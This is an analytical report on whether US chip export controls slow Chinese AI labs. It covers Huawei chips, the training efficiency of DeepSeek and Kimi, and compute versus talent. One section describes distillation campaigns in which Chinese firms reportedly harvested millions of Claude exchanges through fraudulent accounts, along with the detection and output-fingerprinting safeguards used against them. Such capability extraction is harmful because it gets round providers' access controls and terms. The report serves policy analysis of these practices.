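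In a leaked talk with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that these could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training. At the speed they assume for the 950DT, 16,000 of those chips could also pretrain V4-Pro in about two months. The timing is a stronger reason than the number of chips to doubt that this happened, since DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and Huawei began mass-producing the 950PR only that year. DeepSeek could have used older Ascends, but its earlier attempt on those chips failed.

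The strongest evidence for large-scale training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. It says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them without having to repeat any of the run. Meituan didn't name the chips, but it said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the run took about 10^25 operations and 33 days. V4-Pro needed about the same amount of computing, so a Chinese cluster could probably have pretrained it too. The frontier-scale run described earlier is ten times as large and would take the same cluster about 11 months. The account is consistent and technically feasible, but Meituan hasn't released the running time or failure rate needed to confirm it. LongCat 2.0 performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite,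 well below the frontier.

Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one GB300 is equivalent to eight to ten Ascends for training a frontier model, but only about three 950DTs for inference. Based on the chips' specifications, the ratio is about five, so H100e figures overstate what Huawei's chips add to training and understate what they add to inference. By the same estimates, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in about seven weeks, compared with five days for 50,000 GB300s. Experiments and other work could require an additional four or more times the computing used for pretraining.

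### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls. By June 2026, Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the market for AI servers, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all ordered Huawei's Ascend chips, although they compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not depend on it.

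Some of China's progress in AI chips would probably have happened without US export controls. China's 2017 plan for AI already called hardware a weak point, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. Beijing has also protected other industries that faced no American export ban. Brookings gives the example of payment cards, where China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market for years while its own network, UnionPay, improved. Beijing's present block on most Nvidia imports follows the same approach, though the H20 ban of 2025 gave Beijing a much stronger reason.

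The best Chinese AI chip went from less than a tenth of the speed of the best Western one in 2018 to about a third in 2025. But that 2025 chip, Huawei's 910C, relied largely on dies made by TSMC and memory from Korea. Huawei then had to build the 950 with SMIC, and it was slower than the 910C. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in rated performance per chip to grow from about sevenfold in 2026 to 17.5-fold in 2027.

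The ban on selling AI chips to China sends Nvidia's customers to Huawei, while the limits on foundries, equipment and HBM reduce the number and quality of the chips Huawei can offer them. With a sales ban alone, Huawei would have had captive customers and access to TSMC's best factories. China's output is therefore still so small more because of the limits on manufacturing than because of the sales ban.

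The controls have probably helped Chinese software most. Labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and each large model they adapt gives Huawei bugs to fix and ideas for its next chip. Tighter rules could speed this up. Ma Jihua, an analyst quoted by Tao in the state-run Global Times, said a long halt in H200 shipments could hasten the move to Chinese chips for inference. But Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

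The lack of advanced lithography has also pushed Huawei toward LogicFolding, a method of stacking processors on top of each other. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031 without SMIC having to print smaller transistors. It reports that its first partly stacked phone chip, in 2026, was 54% denser than the previous year's chip.

Large AI chips are much harder to stack, because both layers must work. Epoch AI's example implies a 12% yield for a die of 800 square millimeters, so only one or two stacked pairs in a hundred would be free of defects. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack far denser layers. China is already strong in packaging and can still import most of the machines that bond the layers together, so existing controls restrict it less here than in any other part of chipmaking. In late November 2026 Washington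 was considering further limits on chipmaking equipment and AI memory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

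## Efficiency gains at Chinese labs

Chinese labs have also learned to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek did the final training of its V3 model in 2024 with about $5.6 million of chip time, and in 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot greatly reduced the computing power needed to process very long texts. But efficiency multiplies the computing power a lab already has, and US labs can apply most of the same methods to more chips. Efficiency has probably done more to stop Chinese labs from falling further behind than to close the gap.

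### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the cost down by stage:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

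The whole job would take the cluster 57 days. DeepSeek assumed the $2 rental price for an H800. It says the total excludes earlier research and test runs. The total also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. If an H800 cost $27,000, the price reported for an H200, the chips alone cost about $55 million. DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 hours of post-training almost certainly don't include training that model.

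The $5.6 million is therefore comparable with the chip time for another company's final training run, but not with that company's budget.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the 10^26 in the frontier-scale run described earlier. Each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, or 35% of an H800's peak speed at 16 bits. That speed is ordinary, even though DeepSeek did much of the work at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. V3 was therefore cheap to train mainly because the run needed few operations.

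### The techniques in V3

DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, and it uses 5.5% of them for each token. It therefore does about one-eighteenth of the calculations it would do if it used every weight. The real saving in computation is much smaller, because a model that used all its weights for every token could perform as well with fewer than 671 billion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate from earlier studies that the design reduces computation about twofold.

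A mixture of experts reduces computation but needs a lot of memory, because any expert might be needed for the next token. Just storing V3's weights at 8 bits each takes nine H100s. The work also has to be spread fairly evenly across the experts, or some chips sit idle while others fall behind. After every training step, DeepSeek slightly lowers the scores of overused experts and raises those of underused ones, so that the next tokens are spread more evenly.

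Attention is the part of a model that uses earlier text. For every earlier token, each attention layer normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and rereads them whenever the model produces a new token. V3 stores one much shorter list and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Kimi K3 uses the same method in some of its layers. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, calculates that each of those layers stores 1,152 bytes per token instead of 49,152. Storing less eases the limits on memory size and memory speed, so the method helps inference most.

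DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. One unusually large number can force the computer to round all the others crudely, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups to limit the effect of each outlier to its own group. The H800 also added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of almost 2% in one test. DeepSeek got around this by regularly moving the running totals to more precise circuits. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that in a 16-bit run.

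The last problem was the time spent moving data between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and exchanging data between servers took about as long as the calculations. A chip that did one and then the other would spend about half its time waiting for data. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that sends small batches through the model from both ends, so a chip can calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another.

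DeepSeek also reduced traffic between servers by sending each token to experts on at most four of them, because its links carried 160 gigabytes a second within a server but only 50 between servers. The workaround left 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handling communication instead of training.

### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 added

The 2026 models use an even smaller share of their weights for each token, and they save most on long texts.

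| | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Kimi K3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion (5.5%) | 49 billion (3.1%) | 104 billion (3.7%) |
| Attention memory | A short entry for each token | One entry for several tokens | Fixed size in 69 of 93 layers |
| Lowest precision of weights | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |

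V3's attention memory still grows with every token. In some layers, V4 merges the entries for a few neighboring tokens into one and reads only the most relevant merged entries. In other layers, it merges far more tokens into each entry and reads every entry. It also keeps the most recent tokens unmerged, since they usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much attention memory as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

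The smaller V4 Flash uses only 13 billion weights per token, but before post-training it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, so by the six-operations rule its pretraining took about three-quarters of V3's compute. Running it takes about a third as much calculation per token on short texts, and less on long ones. An October 2026 update to its successor cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017* (2026).

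Kimi K3 goes further in most of its layers, which keep a fixed-size summary and update it as each token arrives instead of storing an entry for every token. The summary can't reliably return exact details from far back, so 24 of the 93 layers still use full attention. By codepointer's figures, K3 needs about 28 gigabytes of attention memory for a million tokens. If every layer used V3's method, it would need 107 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold. Below about 2,900 tokens, K3's design takes more memory than V3's method would.

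These changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, according to Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 (2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure refers to how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute. K2 came out in July 2025, a year before K3. In the older Epoch estimate used in the lag formula, the whole field improves 2.8-fold a year, so Moonshot seems to have improved at roughly the usual pace. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but they give no sign that Chinese labs are pulling ahead on efficiency.

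### Whether scarcity caused the gains

Many people took DeepSeek's low costs as evidence that the controls had backfired. When the company released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, commentators attributed the model's cost-effectiveness partly to ingenuity under export controls, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

V3's design closely fits the H800, whose links between chips within a server are less than half as fast as the H100's. Developers often split single calculations across the chips in a server, which relies heavily on those links. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid doing this. V3 also sends each token to at most four servers, a limit that follows from the ratio between the H800's link speeds within and between servers.

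More recently, Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, said on December 6, 2026, that limited computing power was the biggest constraint on its new M4 model. He said his team had responded by redesigning the whole system, raising its efficiency 55-fold in two months (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). He still gave M4 only 50 points out of 100. The 55-fold gain probably applies to running the model on very long texts, since M4's attention now uses only about 0.2% of the data.

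But the export controls did not cause the slowest links in DeepSeek's cluster. Those links ran between servers at 50 gigabytes a second, which is also a normal speed for H100 clusters. DualPipe mainly hides the delay from that traffic, so an American lab training a similar model would have had much the same reason to invent it.

Many of the underlying ideas are also older than the controls or came from other countries. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another developer's models, traces the mixture of experts to papers from 2017 to 2022, most of them by Google researchers. DeepSeek cites work on low-precision training from 2017 onward. V4 uses Muon, a method for adjusting weights during training that American researchers introduced in 2024. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3 compresses the data sent to its experts in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

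DeepSeek's compressed attention memory is a better example of an efficiency gain that the controls may have prompted, since the company introduced it in 2024, well after the first controls. But any company that serves millions of users wants to spend less on memory, and US labs are short of chips too.

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling quickly even without export controls. The estimated 2.8-fold annual drop covers language models from 2012 to 2023, nearly all of them from before the first rule could have had an effect. DeepSeek rated V3 about equal to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out roughly half a year earlier. At the estimated rate, matching models of that age should take about 1.7 times less compute than the originals did, even without a chip shortage.

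The controls probably affected which problems Chinese engineers worked on more than they affected how fast efficiency improved. They may even have slowed some discoveries by limiting experiments.

### Why efficiency need not close the gap

A lab's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by its efficiency. If a Chinese lab finds a method that makes training 2.5 times as efficient and keeps it secret, its lag shrinks by about four and a half months under the lag formula, assuming compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve 2.8-fold each year. If US labs also adopt the method, their effective compute grows 2.5-fold too, and the lag returns to what it was.

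Chinese labs usually publish their methods. Moonshot described K3's new attention method in October 2025, nine months before it released the model, and published K3's weights and technical report 11 days after the launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read about DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods but reveal much less about their own best models. Nobody outside these three companies knows how much of the Chinese work was new to them.

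Chinese labs gain from one another's openness. In November 2026, Moonshot replaced the full attention layers in K3.1 Pro with a design from DeepSeek, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines methods from both companies, according to Raschka. This sharing spares each lab some experiments that would otherwise require chips, which helps explain how China keeps up as well as it does even though its chips are split among many companies.

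Newer chips can also make a software workaround unnecessary. DeepSeek had to use software to scale 8-bit numbers in small groups on its H800s. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do this in hardware, as DeepSeek noted in its V3 report. US labs can buy Blackwells freely.

Labs tend to use efficiency gains to build bigger models. V4 Pro took about three times as many operations to pretrain as V3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, up from 32 billion in K2. In its announcement of K3, Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips. K3 is also not especially cheap for users, at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price it as a discount alternative.

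*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithms that all developers shared made each operation only 7.5 times as productive. That suggests a lab can't stay at the frontier for long without more and more chips. The study also found that the compute needed to reach a given ability differed by up to 61-fold between developers. An exceptionally efficient lab could therefore, in principle, make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but it would have to be much more efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic.

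### Methods that work best at large scale

Some methods save a larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training small models with old and new methods and measuring how much compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements since 2017 saved a modest share of compute, and that share was about the same at every size tested.

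The exception was the move to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, from an older one called the LSTM. The transformer needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. If that trend continues up to the size of typical large training runs in 2023, the transformer would need about 350 times less. A better balance between model size and training data also helps more at larger scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the study reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

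Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from new algorithms. This is good evidence that a university with a few chips gains less from these algorithms than Google does, but it matters less for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about 10^25 operations to pretrain, several hundred times as many as the 2023 runs in the study, so DeepSeek already gets the full benefit of the transformer. The experiments also used models of at most 29 million weights and methods from before 2024, so the figures for large runs are extrapolated far beyond what was tested.

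Chinese labs risk missing undiscovered methods that look poor in small tests but excellent in huge ones, because a lab with only enough chips for small tests would discard them. Moonshot first tried K3's attention method on a model with 48 billion weights, one-sixtieth of K3's size. This is a sensible way to save chips, but it works only for methods that already do well at that size.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs. Labs that expected a lasting shortage might look for and find algorithms that suit smaller runs. This would be the best version of the argument that scarcity drives innovation, but so far it is only a possibility.

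The same study gives a simple extreme case in which capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. For a lab with A = 20 and T = 10, capability is 100, and doubling A to 40 changes nothing. The same doubling takes a lab with T = 40 from 800 to 1,600. In this case, publishing a better algorithm would help only the labs with enough chips to use it.

### If bigger models stop paying off

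Efficiency could matter more if additional compute brings ever smaller improvements. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the part of a transformer's prediction error that training can remove fell in proportion to compute^(−0.093), so ten times as much compute removes only 19% of it.

Suppose a US lab has ten times the effective compute of a Chinese lab. If the Chinese lab's removable error is 1.00, the US lab's is 0.81, a gap of 0.19. If both labs increase their effective compute a hundredfold, which takes about two years at the rates above, the errors fall to 0.65 and 0.53 and the gap shrinks to about 0.13. The Chinese lab is still the same number of months behind, but the difference between the models is smaller.

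*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models with modest training budgets will catch up with the frontier in the long run, as long as some algorithmic progress is shared. It finds that this holds even if some methods favor large scale. Leading companies could slow the catch-up considerably by keeping their best methods to themselves, as the large US labs already do.

The weak point in this argument is the step from prediction error to usefulness. A small difference in error could determine whether an agent finishes a long job or fails halfway, and the private tests described earlier still show large gaps between the best US and Chinese models. The US frontier's gains on Epoch's index since 2024 also don't look like a slowdown. If progress does slow, buyers will care more about price, and DeepSeek's low running costs will be a bigger advantage than they are now.

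## Training on the outputs of US models

Chinese labs also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, which can keep China's lag short even where the chip controls work. Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies. Distillation probably shortens the lag by a few months, but nobody has measured the effect directly.

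### How distillation saves compute

To distill a stronger model (the teacher), a lab sends it many prompts, filters the answers and trains its own model (the student) to predict them one token at a time. In the original method, from 2015, the student learned the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't normally reveal these probabilities, so a rival has to train on the finished text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI prefers to call this synthetic data.

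Distillation helps most before reinforcement learning begins, because a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from. A model that solves a certain kind of coding problem once in 10,000 attempts must generate 10,000 answers, on average, to get one useful example. If imitating a teacher model's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs only ten answers.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes labs also using a US model to invent new tasks, remove errors from training data and grade the answers of the model being trained. Grading matters most for jobs like converting a whole program to another programming language, where no simple test can tell a good result from a bad one. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, doubts that Chinese labs gain much from this, because graders are unreliable and the best US models cost too much to use that way.

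### What copying cannot give

According to Interconnects, once distillation has given a student model a start, the model has to train on its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. A lab that distills therefore still needs chips for the most demanding part of post-training, as well as for pretraining and serving customers.

The student also has to be large enough. DeepSeek used its R1 model to teach several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results:

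| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

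The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it did little better than random guessing among four options. A lab that tested it only on MATH would wrongly conclude that distillation had copied almost all of R1's ability.

A student model can still outperform its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found this in controlled experiments, and Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time ahead of its larger Opus model, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A White House memo of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorized distillation don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. But the lab training the student has to add whatever takes it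 past the teacher.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had gained access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in a letter dated June 10, accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more between April 22 and June 5. That campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

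| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks, agents' reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |

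The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, compiled both disclosures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). Its total of 44.8 million adds Alibaba's figure to Anthropic's rounded 16 million for the other three companies. Adding the four companies' individual figures gives 45.35 million. All these numbers are minimums and cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected.

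The counts also come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical data about the accounts, and that some of the data pointed to particular researchers, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic also supports export controls and used the disclosure to argue for them. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, though Google didn't name the companies involved.

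On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

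Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", according to *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* in PC Gamer. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the dispute to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

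Distillation is a normal technique that US labs routinely use on their own models. The American companies object that rivals used their services to build competing products, which their terms forbid. The policy researcher Helen Toner told the Senate in April that this is a breach of contract (Toner, 2026). Export controls don't currently cover it, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish companies that do it.

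### How much data that is

Lambert guessed that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. At the same rate, all four companies would have collected between 450 billion and 1.1 trillion. That is a small fraction of the 32 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4 Flash, but a lot for post-training. The Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens of example answers for its Olmo 3 model, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1.

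Interconnects calls DeepSeek's share negligible. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, and the upper end is close to the number used to distill R1. But in some of those exchanges DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, which produces little text to imitate. DeepSeek may also have used other US models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the US government that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

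CNAS argues that distillation spares China's scarce chips because American servers generate the data, but the direct saving is small. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight it uses. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but if it used an illustrative 100 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens would take 2.2 × 10^23 operations, about 2% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek V4 Pro. Inference uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even several times that amount would be modest. The Chinese developer saves more by skipping failed experiments and training runs.

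Anthropic argues nearly the opposite, that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips and that chip controls therefore limit it. This argument is weak for the copying itself, because training V4 Pro on 400 billion copied tokens would add only about 1% to its pretraining compute. It is much stronger for the reinforcement learning that follows, where a lab short of chips can't make full use of the good start that copying gives it.

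### How much of China's progress it explains

The ideal way to measure the effect of the copied data would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The available evidence is less direct.

In the Qwen experiments, distilled models matched the GPQA scores of models pretrained with several times as much compute. On MATH, they matched models pretrained with more than a hundred times as much. Epoch AI distrusts such large gains on single benchmarks and looks for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods behind that result, so its contribution was at most sixfold. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation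 can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

The lag formula implies that tripling a lab's effective compute shortens its lag by about five and a half months. Distillation could therefore explain why the measured average lag of seven months is shorter than the national shortage of compute predicts. Sharing among Chinese labs and the choice of which chips to count could also explain the difference.

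As SCSP says, convergence alone can't distinguish copying from China's own engineering. Reading approximate values off an Epoch chart, SCSP puts the gap on the capabilities index at about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about nine by November 2025. Distillation could explain the fall to three, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its model's reasoning, but a Chinese model had already matched GPT-4 in May 2024, before the earliest activity that the US agencies describe. The gap then widened during 2025, although the agencies say distillation continued. It might have widened more without distillation, and Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 accounts for part of the nine points.

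The strengths and weaknesses of Chinese models are also ambiguous evidence of distillation. The models come closest to American ones in coding and science, which are probably easier to distill, and do worse on abstract puzzles. According to CNAS, the same pattern would appear if Chinese labs simply spent their limited compute on the most useful skills.

CNAS nevertheless considers distillation important, arguing that capable companies in a very competitive market wouldn't run such large campaigns if they weren't worthwhile. That is reasonable, but it shows only that the data are worth more than they cost. The benefit could still be small, because access to a model is cheap compared with a cluster of chips. CNAS's other evidence is stronger. A Fudan researcher has said publicly that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and China has a relatively small industry producing the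 expert-written examples that American labs buy from companies such as Scale AI.

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that the effect of distillation is overstated. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills, and sees distillation mainly as a cheap substitute for paying human experts, whom China has in large numbers. A lab can also do without examples altogether. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had seen no worked reasoning from a teacher. This worked, though it was less efficient and the results were a little odd.

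The timing of Kimi K3's release partly supports the skeptics. By scaling01's count, Moonshot released it 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, which left little time to learn from either. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could still have learned a good deal from older Claude models. Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as labs put more effort into reinforcement learning, and notes that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

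### The safeguards since September 2026

In February Anthropic said it was building tools to detect distillation, sharing information with other labs and checking more carefully who opened certain kinds of accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI became much stricter in September, according to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information. Chinese researchers say OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable models now put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The fingerprint could help a company recognize its output in a rival's training data or model. Weaker answers are riskier for the US labs, because legitimate customers flagged by mistake get a worse product.

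In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap between the best US and Chinese models, then about three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation stopped completely. In the lag formula, the extra three to six months correspond to a 1.8- to 3.3-fold loss of effective compute, which is close to Epoch's several-fold estimate. Both estimates are rough judgments, and DeepSeek's has no published method, but its researchers presumably know much better than outsiders how their lab uses American models.

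The reported estimate of a nine-month delay concerns distillation only, though some coverage also attributes the delay to chip restrictions. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and the state of Chinese chips alongside the crackdown on distillation. DeepSeek's researchers made the estimate before BIS announced its November rule on rented chips, so any delay from that rule would add to the nine months.

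DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also disputes the starting point of three to six months. In July he put China's lag at six to 18 months and blamed it mainly on a lack of computing power, according to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026).

The safeguards may not stop distillation for long. Lambert wrote in February that blocking it entirely seemed almost impossible while companies sold access to their best models, and that restricting chips would have far more effect. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) are more hopeful and single out distillation as a problem US labs can plausibly fix. The labs could keep their strongest models for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but they would lose sales.

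If Chinese labs lost access to US models, they would still have the data they have already collected, and once one lab has trained an open model on it, the others can distill from that model freely. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs such as Moonshot more than Alibaba or ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. How long the setback lasts would depend largely on how quickly China can build up its supply of expert-written data.

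The effect hasn't yet appeared in measured lags, such as the 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But Moonshot introduced that model only weeks after the crackdown began, and had probably gathered much of its training data earlier. Models that Chinese labs train entirely under the new safeguards will be a better test.

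## Whether computing power or talent limits Chinese labs more

Computing power probably limits Chinese AI labs more than talent does in 2026. China has plenty of good AI researchers, but its labs lack experience with the very largest training runs, and they can't get much of it without more chips. Money is a third limit, mainly for start-ups, and the export controls make it worse by raising the price of chips in China.

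### What it means for an input to be the limit

The input that limits a lab is the one that would raise its output most if the lab had more of it and nothing else changed. In the simplest case, only one input matters. If every experiment needs one researcher and 100 chips, a lab with 200 researchers and 10,000 chips can run only 100 experiments at a time, and hiring more researchers would not let it run more.

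Real labs can substitute one input for another more easily. Suppose a lab's output is the square root of the product of its chips and researchers. With 10,000 chips and 100 researchers, output is 1,000, and doubling either input raises it by 41%, so chips and researchers both limit the lab. If the lab gets 40,000 chips, output rises to 2,000, and one more researcher now adds about ten units instead of five, which gives the lab more reason to hire. The square root is only an illustration, but it fits Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times as much compute makes research 1.9 times as fast.

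In this model, whether computing power or talent limits a Chinese lab more depends mostly on which it is further behind in. A lab with as many good researchers as its US rival but a quarter of the chips could double its output by closing the gap in chips.

### What Chinese lab leaders say

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has blamed limited access to chips for years. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek was not trying to raise money then, so he wasn't pitching to investors. But blaming the bans also let him avoid faulting his own team.

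Liang went further in the leaked talk to investors. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) quotes minutes in which he attributes all the differences in talent, models and applications to differences in computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek trails the leading US companies by 12 to 18 months and has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. The lag formula gives a lag of about 15 months for a twentyfold shortage, so the two claims are consistent.

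According to the same minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If each counts as one H100, that is about 1/85 of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, much less than a twentieth. The twentieth may refer to the compute for training comparable models instead of to everything each company owns.

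Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg could not verify them. But Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek paused its second funding round partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). That reaction suggests the minutes are at least roughly right.

Liang was also asking investors for money that would largely go to chips, which gave him a reason to present chips as what DeepSeek lacked. His statement that the company was more than a year behind is more believable because it did not obviously help him raise money. He also reportedly said that big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. If so, the shortage was serious but not absolute.

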